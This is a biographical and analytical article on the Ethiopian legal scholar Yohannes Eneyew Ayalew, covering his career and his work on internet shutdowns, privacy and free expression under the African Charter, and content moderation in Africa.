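# Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew: career and work on digital rights in Africa

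## Education, teaching and research posts

Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew is an Ethiopian legal scholar who works on digital rights, meaning human rights as they apply online, such as free expression, privacy and access to the internet. He is known mainly for writing about how the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's principal human rights treaty, applies to conflicts between free expression and privacy on the internet. He has also written at length about internet shutdowns and how social media companies police posts in Africa. He trained and first taught in Ethiopia, earned his doctorate in Australia, and has since held research posts in Jerusalem and Sydney. A speaker biography from WEXFO, a Norwegian free-speech conference, describes him as a human rights activist as well as an academic.

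### From Wollo to Monash

Ayalew earned an LLB from Wollo University in northern Ethiopia in 2014, a master's degree in public international law from Addis Ababa University in 2017, and a master's degree in international human rights law from the University of Groningen in the Netherlands in 2018. These dates come from his Just Security author page, *Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew*, which lists the Wollo degree as summa cum laude. But his Hebrew University of Jerusalem staff profile, also titled *Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew*, lists it as cum laude, with a Vice President's Gold Medal for the highest academic achievement.

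Ayalew began teaching at Samara University, in Ethiopia's Afar region. His profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists him as a lecturer there from 2015 to 2017, but he signed a July 2019 post on the Oxford Human Rights Hub blog, *A Tale of Two Prime Ministers*, as Lecturer in Media Law at Samara. He may have kept the job while he studied at Groningen, or returned to it afterwards. The post dealt with internet shutdowns under two successive Ethiopian prime ministers, and he wrote it within weeks of two such shutdowns in June 2019. He moved from Samara to Bahir Dar University, where he taught and researched media law and human rights from 2019 to 2020, according to The Conversation.

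By 2020 he was also a doctoral candidate at Monash University in Melbourne. He listed both Monash and Bahir Dar as affiliations in *Assessing the limitations to freedom of expression on the internet in Ethiopia* (2020), and thanked his Monash supervisors, Moira Paterson and Joanna Kyriakakis, for their comments on its later parts. Monash funded the research. His doctoral project seems to have narrowed over time. An early Monash profile, *Yohannes Ayalew*, which lists a single article from 2019, describes the subject broadly as internet freedom in Africa. By 2021 the subject was the balance between free expression and privacy online, according to the note to his blog post for the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law, Monash's human rights institute, where he was a PhD affiliate (Ayalew, 2021).

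Ayalew received his PhD in 2024. In his thesis, *Balancing the Rights to Freedom of Expression and to Privacy* (2024), he argues for a distinctly African way of settling conflicts between the two rights. Monash has embargoed the thesis until 5 March 2027, so for now readers have to rely on his articles and book chapters for the argument.

After his doctorate, he stayed at Monash for a time as a tutor and sessional academic, the Australian term for teaching staff hired by the semester. He is no longer affiliated with Monash, but some author pages are out of date. His Tech Policy Press author page, for instance, still lists him as "currently" a sessional academic there.

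### Yale, Jerusalem and Sydney

Ayalew was one of the first scholars in the Majority World Initiative at Yale Law School. Yale's Information Society Project, a centre for work on law and technology, launched the initiative in November 2022 to support researchers from the Global South who study social media. "Majority World" is another name for the Global South, which some people prefer because most of humanity lives there. Campbell (2024) reports in *Dang Nguyen inaugural scholar of Yale Law School's Majority World Initiative* that the first cohort had eight members, including lawyers, academics and policymakers, and that they published a series of essays on propaganda and social media governance in their own regions.

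His main research post since Monash has been a postdoctoral fellowship at the Faculty of Law of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He works there on *Three Generations of Digital Human Rights*, a five-year project led by the international lawyer Yuval Shany and funded by the European Research Council. According to the project's home page, the first generation adapts existing rights, such as privacy, to life online. The second consists of new rights with no clear offline equivalent, such as a right of access to the internet. In the third, online platforms that wield power much as states do might come to owe human rights duties, and "virtual persons" might come to hold rights. The researchers also study protection outside human rights law, including platforms' own community standards and rights that engineers build into the design of a product.

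According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the team traces how digital rights emerged, looks for gaps and conflicts between old and new rights, and compares the field with human rights law in general. It also interviews the people affected and tests the results against theories of rights and of corporate responsibility. Ayalew studies how the African, European and Inter-American human rights systems add to international human rights law, the universal body of rights treaties and standards, and where they depart from it. His work responds to a criticism, included in his Hebrew University of Jerusalem profile, that the universal law often overlooks conditions in the Global South, starting with the number of people who are not online.

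In 2026 he also became a George Flannery Visiting Fellow at Sydney Law School, which started its visiting scheme in 2023 and chose nine fellows for 2026. The University of Sydney's *Sydney Law School announces 2026 Visiting Fellows* (2026) describes the Flannery fellowships as intended for early and mid-career researchers with the potential to lead their fields, while established professors receive a separate title. Fellows receive a contribution to travel and living costs, so this is a research visit rather than a teaching appointment. Ayalew lists the fellowship and the Jerusalem post in his EJIL: Talk! biography, *Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew*. In it he also announces a monograph due from Oxford University Press in 2027, *Balancing Freedom of Expression and Privacy in the Digital Age: An African Approach*, which builds on his thesis topic.

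### Where he publishes

His first listed article, published in 2017 in the Ethiopian journal *Mizan Law Review*, was about how Ethiopian construction contracts divide risk between the parties. He turned to digital questions two years later and has worked on them since.

| Year | Article | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Risk Allocation Norms of Civil Construction Contracts in Ethiopia | *Mizan Law Review* |
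| 2019 | The Internet shutdown muzzle(s) freedom of expression in Ethiopia | *Information & Communications Technology Law* |
| 2020 | Assessing the limitations to freedom of expression on the internet in Ethiopia | *African Human Rights Law Journal* |
| 2020 | Defining "Hate Speech" under the Hate Speech Suppression Proclamation in Ethiopia | *Ethiopian Human Rights Law Series* |
| 2021 | From Digital Authoritarianism to Platforms' Leviathan Power | *Mizan Law Review* |
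| 2022 | Untrodden paths towards the right to privacy in the digital era | *International Data Privacy Law* |
| 2022 | Let the NetWork (with Christopher Yaw Nyinevi) | *African Journal of International Economic Law* |
| 2025 | A Third-World Critique of the International Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation | *Transnational Legal Theory* |
| 2025 | Linguistic Blind Spots in Platform Content Moderation in Ethiopia | *Modern Languages Open* |
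| 2026 | Between Shut It Off and Keep It On | *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law* |

The list draws on The Conversation's record, which stops in 2023, and on the Jerusalem project's list, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Publications*. His staff profile also names the *Human Rights Law Review* among his journals. Up to 2020 he wrote about Ethiopia, mostly about its government's interference with the internet. He then broadened his work to cover the continent and internet companies. The 2026 article returns to shutdowns, this time under international law as a whole. He has also continued to write about Ethiopia. One of the two 2025 articles is a case study of Facebook there, and he and Lea Mehari Redae wrote a chapter on shutdowns and armed conflict in Ethiopia for a 2025 Bloomsbury book.

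He writes for a wider audience mostly on legal blogs. He and Shany wrote posts for *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, on an African Union position on cyberspace and on a proposed right to control one's own data. His 2026 post there covered the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance. He has also written about content moderation for Tech Policy Press (May 2025) and, with Maria O'Sullivan, for Just Security (April 2026). His posts for the Castan Centre and the Oxford Human Rights Hub date from his years as a lecturer and doctoral student. In May 2025 he and Shany sent comments to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights on its draft study of AI and other new technologies. That December he and O'Sullivan made a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions.

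One post covers a very different subject from the others, a dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea over land, sea and islands that the International Court of Justice decided on 19 May 2025. Ayalew explains in the opening, which appears in EJIL: Talk!'s *Borders* category, that the Court relied on a 1900 boundary treaty between France and Spain, the two countries' former colonial rulers, and on those rulers' administrative acts. It rejected the "Bata Convention", which the two African states had signed in 1974. The post's title refers to the doctrine of intertemporal law, under which a court judges an act by the law in force when the act took place. For African borders, that usually means the law of the colonial powers, and Ayalew presents this as an obstacle to decolonising international law.

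Ayalew relies on Judge Yusuf's objection to the Court's reasoning, which he summarises as a criticism of its use of both colonial-era doctrines and instruments. The objection was narrower than that. Yusuf (2025), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, agreed with the Court's findings and thought the 1900 treaty was enough to support them. He wanted the Court to drop concepts such as acquisitive prescription, by which a state gains title to territory through long and unchallenged possession, because he held that continuing to use them legitimised them. The post is consistent with Ayalew's stated interest in Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school that examines how international law reflects colonial history and disadvantages the Global South. He later brings the same suspicion to the rules that platforms apply to speech.

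### The African Charter and the 2019 Declaration

Most of this work rests on the African Charter, a treaty that African states adopted in 1981 and that came into force in 1986. Ethiopia is a party to it. According to the *African Human Rights Yearbook* (2018), a joint publication of the regional system's three bodies, these are the African Commission, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, and a committee of experts on the rights of children. The Commission examines reports from states, hears complaints, and issues recommendations and interpretive texts. The Court gives binding judgments, but individuals can take a case directly to it only against a state that has made a separate declaration allowing this.

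Much of the Charter resembles the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the United Nations treaty that protects free expression in Article 19 and privacy in Article 17, but two groups of articles differ. Articles 19 to 24 of the Charter give peoples rights to equality with other peoples, existence and self-determination, their natural resources, development, peace and a satisfactory environment. Article 1 of the ICCPR also gives peoples a right to self-determination, but nearly all its other rights belong to individuals. Articles 27 to 29 of the Charter give each person duties to family, society and the state, and require people to exercise their rights with due regard to the rights of others, collective security, morality and the common interest. The ICCPR has no comparable list. In his chapter *An old question in a new domain*, Ayalew cites the legal scholar Makau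 Mutua for the view that these duties exist to balance individual rights against the interests of the community. But a government could turn them against its critics, since one of the duties is not to compromise the security of the state.

The Charter's text gives little protection to the two rights that concern Ayalew most, freedom of expression and privacy. Article 9 protects the right to express opinions "within the law". Lawyers call this a claw-back clause because, on its face, it lets a state take the right away by passing a statute. Under the ICCPR, a restriction must be set out in law and also be necessary for one of a short list of aims. The Charter does not mention privacy by name. Article 60 does link the Charter to wider law by directing the Commission to draw inspiration from international human rights law, including United Nations instruments.

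The Commission has filled part of the gap with its own declarations. Its first declaration on free expression, in 2002, had little to do with the internet. The replacement, the 2019 Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa, covers online media, privacy, and internet intermediaries such as social media platforms, and it bars states from disrupting internet access. Under Principle 40, everyone has a right to privacy, including confidential communications and protection of personal information, and may communicate online anonymously or under a pseudonym. These declarations do not bind states as a treaty would. Ayalew called state assent the "Achilles heel" of building a privacy right from later texts of this kind, because he thought the approach was unlikely to work unless governments accepted that the right exists under the Charter.

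## Free expression and privacy online under the African Charter

Ayalew began with internet shutdowns in Ethiopia, his own country. Ethiopians lost internet access twice in June 2019, first over fears that school exam papers would leak online, and then after gunmen killed several senior officials. In a post on these shutdowns, Ayalew argued that Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed, whom many people praised for his human rights record, had continued the practice of his predecessor, Hailemariam Desalegn. Hailemariam's government had cut the internet more than three times between 2016 and March 2018, to stop exam cheating, protect national security or put down protests. Abiy's government gave similar reasons.

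In the post, Ayalew accepted partial shutdowns to stop hate speech from spreading. He also accepted the 2016 exam shutdown, because the Ministry of Education had announced it in advance, students needed to finish their exams without trouble, and email and other essential services stayed on. This seems generous, since he says in the same post that Ethiopia had no legal framework for shutdowns. A ministry's notice is not a law, so it is hard to see how the exam shutdown met the requirement that a restriction rest on law. He wanted the country's new communications regulator to write such a framework, and he urged lawyers to sue Ethio Telecom, the state-owned company that was then the only internet provider.

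### A test for limits on speech

In his 2020 article Ayalew turned from the ICCPR, which he had used in the post, to the African Charter. Because of the claw-back clause in Article 9, he had to assemble most of the test from other articles, the Commission's decisions and the 2019 Declaration. A lawful restriction has to pass four steps:

1. Legality: a public law must authorise the restriction, and it must be precise enough for people to know what they may say. The Commission has held that a national law cannot set aside the Charter right, so passing a statute is not enough.
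2. Legitimacy: the restriction must serve one of the interests that Article 27 tells people to respect, such as collective security.
3. Necessity: it must meet a pressing and substantial need, with a direct and immediate connection to the speech in question.
4. Proportionality: the Commission asks whether the state had sufficient reasons, a less restrictive alternative, a fair procedure and safeguards against abuse, and whether its action destroys the essence of the right.

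Ayalew acknowledges that necessity and proportionality do not appear in the Charter's text. But necessity has firm support because the African Court applied it in *Konaté v Burkina Faso*, a binding judgment. The Commission set out its questions on proportionality in a case about Zimbabwe's closure of a newspaper. It has also held that an emergency does not by itself justify limiting a Charter right. This matters in Ethiopia, where a 2016 emergency directive let officials close "any means of communication" without a court order whenever they believed it necessary. Ayalew finds that a second directive, from February 2018, fails the legality step.

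Most of the other measures he examines fail too. He spends longest on the Hate Speech and Disinformation Proclamation of 2020, which punishes speech that deliberately promotes "hatred" but never defines the word. It also punishes false statements that are highly likely to cause unrest, if the speaker should have known they were false. Sharing a post counts as spreading it, but liking it does not. If the account has more than 5,000 followers, the penalty can reach three years in prison and a fine of 100,000 birr, about US$3,000 at the time. Ayalew calls the threshold arbitrary and notes that even the 50,000-birr fine for hate speech is a hundred times the fine for female genital mutilation. He concludes that the law is too vague to pass the legality step and also fails on necessity.

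His argument on necessity is the weaker of the two. He suggests that Ethiopia's ethnically organised politics and long history of repression, rather than hate speech itself, cause the violence, and that more speech is a better remedy than punishment. But he offers little evidence for separating the two causes, and the deputy attorney-general had defended the law by pointing to ethnic and religious attacks, deaths and displacement. Ayalew also ends the article by asking social media companies to remove hate speech and disinformation within 24 hours of a notice, the same deadline as in the Proclamation. Companies would surely struggle to apply the definitions in that time if they are too vague for a court.

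Ayalew more briefly criticizes two older laws for leaving so much to the authorities' discretion. The Computer Crime Proclamation of 2016 makes it punishable by prison to spread writing or video online that is likely to cause violence, but doesn't specify what sort of content that is. Under the 2009 anti-terrorism law, which Ethiopia has since replaced, a court convicted Yonatan Tesfaye, a former spokesman for the opposition Blue Party, of encouraging terrorism in a Facebook post, without defining "encouragement".

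The article also covers website blocking. The government unblocked hundreds of sites in 2018, but blocking resumed a year later and affected WhatsApp, Facebook and the magazine site *African Arguments*. Ayalew treats government-imposed filtering as prior censorship that no state can justify. The 2019 Declaration is less strict because it allows blocking that is justifiable under international human rights law.

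### The June 2019 shutdown, step by step

The shutdown after the killings shows how the test works. On 22 June 2019 gunmen killed the president of the Amhara region and, in Addis Ababa, top military officers. The internet went down across the country for a total of 13 days, according to the Internet Society, a non-profit that tracks shutdowns. Ayalew judges this shutdown only on proportionality, but his definitions are enough to apply the other steps of the test.

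The government had a weak case on legality. Ethio Telecom apologised for the interruption but did not explain it, and Ayalew had found no law on shutdowns that could have authorised it. He holds that a shutdown ordered covertly or without an obvious legal basis fails the legality step. A restriction has to pass every step, so failing this one is enough to make it unjustified.

The government has an easier case on legitimacy. It described the killings as part of a failed coup, and Ayalew's definition of collective security covers a violent attempt to overthrow a government. The definition does not cover saving a government from embarrassment, which is one reason the lack of an explanation matters.

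To show necessity, the government would have to connect the danger to what people were saying online, for example by showing that the plotters were using messaging apps to organise further attacks. It might have managed this for the first few hours, but it would have found it much harder to justify cutting off email, news and mobile banking for days afterwards.

Ayalew finds the shutdown disproportionate because the government neither confined it to one area nor set an end date. The government also had narrower options. On 10 June, an unexplained block had taken down Telegram and WhatsApp but left the rest of the internet up, according to Garowe Online's *Ethiopia restores internet access following coup attempt*. Blocking two apps would raise its own problems under the test, but it would affect much less speech than a national blackout.

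He is more lenient about a shutdown during a strike by soldiers, which he treats as proportionate because it affected only Addis Ababa. Under his own test, the shutdown may still have been unlawful because it lacked a legal basis. He also praises the 2019 Declaration for prohibiting any disruption of internet access, but does not reconcile this with using a four-part test to decide which disruptions to allow.

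Ethiopia had around 30 internet shutdowns from 2016 to 2024, according to ISS Africa's *Offline and silenced*. When war broke out in September 2026 between the federal army and forces from the Tigray region, the monitoring group NetBlocks detected a disruption that matched reports of a telecoms blackout in Tigray, according to Polity's *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026). Times of Suriname's *Internet restricted after fighting breaks out in Ethiopia* reported that Ethio Telecom's services were completely down, but those of Safaricom, a much smaller private operator, still worked.

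### Finding privacy in the Charter

The Charter has an article on free expression but none on privacy. In his 2021 post, Ayalew describes two responses to this gap. Some scholars consider the Charter imperfect and think states should amend it, which would take considerable effort. Others think it already protects privacy by implication, through its articles on dignity, liberty and security, the integrity of the person, and health.

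Singh and Power belong to the second camp. In *The privacy awakening* (2019), they argue that the Commission could read privacy into the Charter on its own initiative, and that this would be quicker and less intrusive than an amendment. They rely partly on a Nigerian case in which the Commission recognised rights to housing and food that the Charter does not list. They also cite the Indian Supreme Court, which found a right to privacy in a constitution that does not mention one.

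Ayalew also prefers reading a right to privacy into the Charter, and he looks for support in the Charter's history and in the rules for interpreting treaties. The jurist Kéba Mbaye wrote an early draft of the Charter in 1979, and its Article 24(2) protected people from arbitrary or abusive interference in their private life, family, home or correspondence. The idea of privacy was therefore there from the beginning, but the draft can also support the conclusion that the Charter excludes it, because the drafters dropped the clause.

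In his chapter for *Data privacy law in Africa* (2024), edited by Abdulrauf and Dube, Ayalew considers why the Charter has no explicit right to privacy. He thinks the drafters may have wanted more room for peoples' rights and African traditional values, and may have valued free speech above privacy. If he is right, reading privacy into the Charter as an equal of free expression reverses the drafters' choice. Later agreement among states can justify that reversal, but the drafters' intentions can't.

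Ayalew bases one of his two arguments for a right to privacy on Article 60, which links the Charter to international law. The article names the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects privacy, and also brings in the ICCPR's privacy article. He concedes that the clause is very broad. If it lets the Commission import any right from any UN instrument, states can no longer tell what they agreed to when they ratified the Charter.

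His other argument relies on what states have done since 1981. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning and of later practice that shows such agreement. Ayalew points to the African children's charter of 1990, which protects a child's privacy, and to the Commission's declarations, especially Principle 40 of the 2019 Declaration.

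Principle 40 is the clearest text Ayalew relies on, but it has a weakness as evidence. Under the conclusions he uses from the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops international law, a statement by an expert body can prompt an agreement or practice of states but cannot count as one on its own. This is why he worries about state consent.

National constitutions might be better evidence. According to Media Defence's *Data Privacy and Data Protection*, all African states but one protect privacy in their constitutions. But a constitution counts as evidence only if the state was applying the Charter when it adopted or used the clause. In another chapter of the 2024 volume, Makulilo traces privacy clauses in African constitutions to the departing colonial powers, which makes it harder to link these clauses to the Charter.

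Ayalew also admits that there is little case law on digital privacy. The regional bodies had developed none by 2021, so he looked to South Africa, where the High Court in 2019 and the Constitutional Court in 2021 found the government's bulk surveillance of communications unlawful. He expected such rulings to influence the regional bodies only slowly. There has since been some progress on consent. The Malabo Convention, an African Union treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, came into force in June 2023, although it binds only states that have ratified it.

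### When the two rights conflict

If the Charter protects both rights, courts need a way to decide how far to limit each when they conflict. Ayalew wrote his doctoral thesis on this question. In the abstract, he proposes "balancing touchstones", factors for a court to weigh, based on a communal conception of human rights that underlies the Charter's peoples' rights and individual duties. The thesis is under embargo, so the 2024 chapter is the best guide to his method.

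In the chapter, Ayalew describes two kinds of balancing. A court may decide that one right outweighs the other, or it may look for an arrangement that gives due weight to both. He considers the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection that balancing turns rights into mere policy preferences and leaves judges without a rational standard. Ayalew sides with the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who replied that judges can rationally assess how seriously a measure interferes with a right and how much the competing interest matters. He adds proportionality as a safeguard so that balancing does not eliminate the right.

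A communal conception changes what has to be balanced. On a more individualist view, a person holds a right and the state must justify each exception to it. Under the Charter, both the person who publishes and the person who objects already have duties to others, and the common interest counts from the outset. Ayalew also cites the international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi's point that balancing always reflects a society's cultural and political assumptions. This is probably the best argument for an African approach, because a court that adopts another region's balance also adopts the assumptions behind it.

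In the chapter, Ayalew says there is little African case law outside South Africa on conflicts between free expression and privacy, so he borrows six factors from the European Court of Human Rights for cases where someone publishes personal information. In one of his examples, from Iceland, prosecutors dropped two rape charges against a man, and another man then altered a photograph of him and posted it on Instagram with a caption calling him a rapist. The European Court ruled in favor of privacy and noted that material on the internet can do more harm to private life than material in the press.

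A South African case from 2007 is harder. The *Sunday Times* reported that the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, had drunk alcohol in hospital while taking painkillers and sleeping tablets. Its source was her medical records, which someone had obtained unlawfully. The High Court decided the case under the limitation clause in South Africa's constitution, but the European factors fit the facts well:

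| Factor | The minister's case | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to public debate | A health minister's conduct bears on her fitness for office | Publication |
| How well known the person is, and the subject | She sat in the cabinet, but medical records are intimate | Publication, less strongly |
| The person's earlier conduct | Ayalew reports nothing on this | Neither |
| How the publisher got the information, and its accuracy | The records were unlawfully obtained | Privacy |
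| Content, form and consequences | The headline called it a "booze binge" | Privacy |
| Severity of the sanction | A ban on further reporting would restrict the press heavily | Publication |

A judge weighing these factors could reasonably decide either way. The High Court favoured publication. It gave most weight to the public interest in a minister's conduct, and held that even unlawfully obtained information can contribute to democratic debate.

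A communal conception could strengthen the case for publication, since a minister has duties to the community and the community has an interest in knowing whether she meets them. It could also strengthen the case for privacy, because the newspaper has duties too, including due regard for the rights of others. Ayalew does not rank these duties in the chapter, so the communal conception adds considerations but does not settle which should prevail.

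The same difficulty arises with the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask for the removal of personal information or of search results that lead to it. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the European Union's Court of Justice held that a man could ask Google to remove search results for his name that led to a newspaper's record of debt proceedings against him in 1998. The court found that privacy generally outweighed the public's interest in finding such a page, though the balance could depend on how sensitive the information was and on the person's role in public life. Ayalew notes that removal affects the free expression of the publisher, people searching for the information, and arguably the search engine itself.

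In Africa, the Malabo Convention lets people demand the erasure of data that are inaccurate, equivocal or out of date, or that the holder had no right to collect or keep. The 2019 Declaration, as Ayalew describes it, covers only data that the holder had no right to collect or keep. An African debtor with the same complaint could therefore argue under the Convention that the record was out of date, but would have little basis for a claim under the Declaration if the record was accurate and lawful. Neither text sets out how a court should weigh the public's interest in the record, and Ayalew found no African judgment that does. He recommends deciding case by case, using the factors that courts elsewhere have developed.

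### Doubts about an African idea of privacy

Other contributors to the 2024 volume question whether there is an African idea of privacy to build on. Patricia Boshe, a researcher on data protection law, wants one but says nobody has worked it out yet. She finds hints of an African approach in African Union documents, but no clear statement of what it involves. African states have largely copied their data protection laws from the European Union, along with the idea of privacy behind them.

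Boshe also thinks the drafters left privacy out of the Charter because the version in the Universal Declaration was too individualist for a treaty that promotes communal values. If so, Ayalew's Article 60 route would bring back the version they rejected. She proposes a form of group privacy, in which courts would weigh an individual's claim alongside the group's, and community elders or organisations could sue on the group's behalf. This would change the balancing exercise more than extra factors would. For instance, if someone agreed to publish details of an inherited illness, relatives might still object in the family's name.

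A more basic doubt is whether communal values support privacy at all. Makulilo calls privacy a Western concept and cites the legal scholar Serge Gutwirth's view that it "stands for little" in sub-Saharan Africa. Boshe quotes other scholars who argue that *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that a person is a person through other people, leaves little room for privacy and treats it as a kind of secrecy. If they are right, communal touchstones would tend to favour disclosure, and privacy would prevail less often than in Europe. Boshe disagrees, arguing that African communities put the group first but still leave people their own thoughts, possessions and private lives.

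Ayalew will have to address these doubts in his planned monograph, subtitled *An African Approach*. He would answer them most convincingly with a case in which his touchstones and the European ones lead to different results, and a reason to prefer his.

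## Content moderation and the case for an African approach

Ayalew's early work was about what governments may do to online speech. In *From Digital Authoritarianism to Platforms' Leviathan Power* (2021), he turned to social media companies, which decide through content moderation whether to remove, limit, label or leave up what users post. He compared their power to that of sovereign states and asked them to take a human rights-based approach to using it.

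Ayalew's approach starts with the four steps he applies to states, from legality to proportionality. He adds process requirements, such as transparency and oversight, and procedural requirements, such as a remedy for users whose posts a company wrongly removes. He accepts that human rights treaties do not bind companies directly and relies instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding 2011 standard under which companies should respect rights and check their operations for harm.

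He thought companies were removing legitimate content while leaving harmful content up. YouTube had removed channels that documented abuses in the Syrian war. In Ethiopia, the national human rights commission found that unregulated hate speech on social media had abetted crimes against humanity after the assassination of the musician Hachalu Hundessa.

His main example was a post by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, on 1 June 2021. Buhari addressed separatists whom the authorities blamed for attacks on government buildings in the south-east. He recalled the civil war that ended in 1970 and warned that those who had fought in it "will treat them in the language they understand". Twitter removed the post as abusive, and on 5 June Nigeria suspended Twitter. The separatist leader Nnamdi Kanu had meanwhile posted that any soldiers sent to the region would die there, and Twitter took three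 days to remove his post.

Ayalew concluded that removing Buhari's post violated freedom of expression under African human rights law. The African Court protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs, and he thought the post did not incite imminent violence. He also thought Twitter's moderators should have considered the trauma of the war and Nigeria's long struggle to stay united. But a moderator who knew that history might also have read the post as a threat from a man who commanded an army, and some observers accused Buhari of targeting the Igbo people. Ayalew doesn't apply his own four steps to the removal, which might have revealed this problem.

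Ayalew already doubted the approach in 2021 because companies could adopt the language of human rights without changing much. He therefore asked African states to draft a binding instrument and companies to hire more diverse policy teams.

### The third-world critique

In *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation* (2024), an essay for Tech Policy Press, Ayalew criticises companies for basing their rules on international human rights law and neglecting African human rights law. He still thinks the human rights-based approach has much merit, and his 2021 work also drew on the African Charter.

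The essay draws on Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL). Ayalew adopts the argument of Antony Anghie, a leading TWAIL scholar, that human rights ideals took shape during the colonial encounter. He also adopts Makau Mutua's view that a narrow, individualist idea of rights cannot solve the problems of post-colonial African states.

Ayalew's most basic criticism is that international human rights law centres on the individual and so overlooks users in societies built around communal values. His evidence is the African Charter, which includes peoples' rights and duties to the community. But a treaty agreed by African states is limited evidence of what African users want from Facebook. The contrast with international law is also less sharp than he suggests, since the ICCPR requires states to prohibit incitement to hatred against national, racial and religious groups. The complaint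 about individualism isn't only African, either. Griffin (2023) makes a similar one about European regulation in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, arguing that individual rights cannot adequately deal with collective problems such as discriminatory moderation.

He has better evidence that companies neglect African law. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commits itself in its human rights policy to the UN Guiding Principles, the main UN human rights texts and a declaration on labour rights, but does not mention the African Charter. It also names further instruments that it uses "depending on the circumstances". *International human rights law in content moderation* (Di Stefano, 2025) lists these, including the European Union's rights charter and the American Convention on Human Rights. Since Meta uses law from other regions, a reliance on universal standards would not explain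 why it omits the African Charter.

He also criticises how platforms handle language and context. Meta and its competitors do not publish their rules in most African languages and offer little support in them. Facebook said it had more than 15,000 human moderators worldwide, but did not say how many worked on each country. In *Why Africa Is Sounding the Alarm on Platforms' Shift in Content Moderation* (2025), he argues that large language models also handle African languages inadequately. He gives no error rates for particular systems or languages, and the claim will need rechecking as models change.

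This may be the most serious failure in practice, but it is a strange criticism of human rights law, because companies already have a responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles to look for the harms they cause and prevent them. A company that cannot read the posts it hosts is not doing that, and Ayalew himself says that platforms fall short of the Principles here. The remedy would be to apply the existing approach properly.

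Ayalew developed the critique in a 2025 article for *Transnational Legal Theory*. He says companies still fail users in the Global South, particularly in Africa, even when they use automated tools and language models to help moderate content.

### Testing the African approach

Ayalew proposes replacing the current system with an "African approach to content moderation". Moderators would protect peoples' rights alongside individual ones, consider duties to the community when they balance speech against harm, and draw on social norms such as *ubuntu*. Companies would put more money into local languages and appoint linguistically and culturally diverse policy teams. He argues for this approach on the grounds that a decision about a post in Africa affects a community as well as the person who wrote it. He acknowledges that the contours of the approach "seem broad".

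Buhari's post is a good test case because people disagreed about whether it warned rebels or threatened an ethnic group. Local-language moderation would make little difference, since the post was in English. Local knowledge would help more, but moderators from different parts of Nigeria might well interpret its reference to the war differently.

Peoples' rights don't settle the question either. The Igbo could say that the post threatened their equality and security as a people. But the Charter does not define a people, so the government could answer that the relevant people is the whole nation, whose unity the separatists were attacking. The Charter also gives everyone a duty to respect others without discrimination, which counts against the post, and duties to strengthen national solidarity and defend the country's territorial integrity, which count in its favour. A moderator guided by *ubuntu*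 might label the post or reply publicly instead of removing it, but Ayalew doesn't explain how a moderator should apply the concept.

A moderator could therefore use the African approach to justify either removing or keeping the post that Ayalew wanted Twitter to leave up. In an easier case, such as a post in Tigrinya calling for attacks on another ethnic group, both the African and the international approach would support removing it, so the outcome would depend on whether anyone at the company could read Tigrinya.

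It is also unclear who would speak for the community under this test. Ayalew's diverse policy teams would still work for the company. Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, argues that basing moderation on human rights shifts power to experts under the illusion of empowering the people. Replacing the experts' texts with African ones would not obviously change this. Members of a community may also disagree about its values. *Bias in Social Media Content Management* (2023) cites the TWAIL scholar B.S. Chimni to support the point that privilege and disadvantage vary within places as well as between them. If the most powerful members of a community define its values, moderators may use those values against dissenters and minorities.

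Governments could do the same with duties. Zambia was due to host RightsCon, a digital rights conference where Ayalew had presented part of his 2021 article, in May 2026. The government postponed the event, which was then cancelled, reportedly because the authorities wanted the topics to fit Zambia's "national values". *Intersession Report* (Topsy-Sonoo, 2026) records both this and the case of Moussa Mara, whom a court in Mali sentenced to two years in prison, reportedly over a post on X. The charges included undermining the credibility of the state. Topsy-Sonoo, the African Commission's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote to both governments.

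The Commission itself may not reliably guard against this. Aman (2026) reports that discussion of a draft declaration alarmed civil society groups at the Commission's May 2026 session. The themes listed in the post include respect for institutions and the "moral health of society".

Ayalew could answer by citing the 2019 Declaration, which lets states make platforms remove content only under certain conditions. He could also say that duties count only at the last step of his test, after a restriction has passed legality, legitimacy and necessity. He writes in the essay that duties help determine how far a platform may interfere with a right. That fits this reading, but he doesn't rule out a wider one.

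### Is human rights law the problem?

Di Stefano, an international lawyer, defends human rights law against critics, including Dvoskin and Griffin, who think it unsuited to content moderation. She published a short version of her argument, *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation* (2024), two days before Ayalew's essay in the same symposium. Their full articles appeared in the same journal in 2025. She does not name Ayalew in either version, so she does not appear to be replying to him.

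Di Stefano responds to four criticisms: that human rights law is for states, that it is too vague, that companies use it to look legitimate, and that its sources do not bind them. She argues that these difficulties aren't peculiar to social media and that critics have "misdiagnosed" them. The critics assume the traditional view that states make international law for states. In her view, companies and their oversight bodies are now helping to change the law by using it.

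Her discussion of vagueness is the most useful for Ayalew. She says human rights law doesn't give one correct answer to a moderation question, but courts have always developed rights by interpreting them. For example, the European Court of Human Rights held in 2024 that the right to private and family life requires states to act on climate change. If courts can interpret rights that broadly, they can presumably interpret them to cover communal interests too, and Ayalew could pursue his African reading within human rights law.

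She also thinks that people can hold a company even to an insincere commitment. In a 2019 case about the mining group Vedanta, the UK Supreme Court held that a parent company's published policies could help create a legal duty to people its subsidiaries harm. Ayalew holds Meta to its own commitments when he criticises its record in Ethiopia.

But she doesn't answer his complaint that companies leave out African law. Her examples of institutions developing rights are European courts and UN bodies, and the law can keep changing while most of the changes come from the same places.

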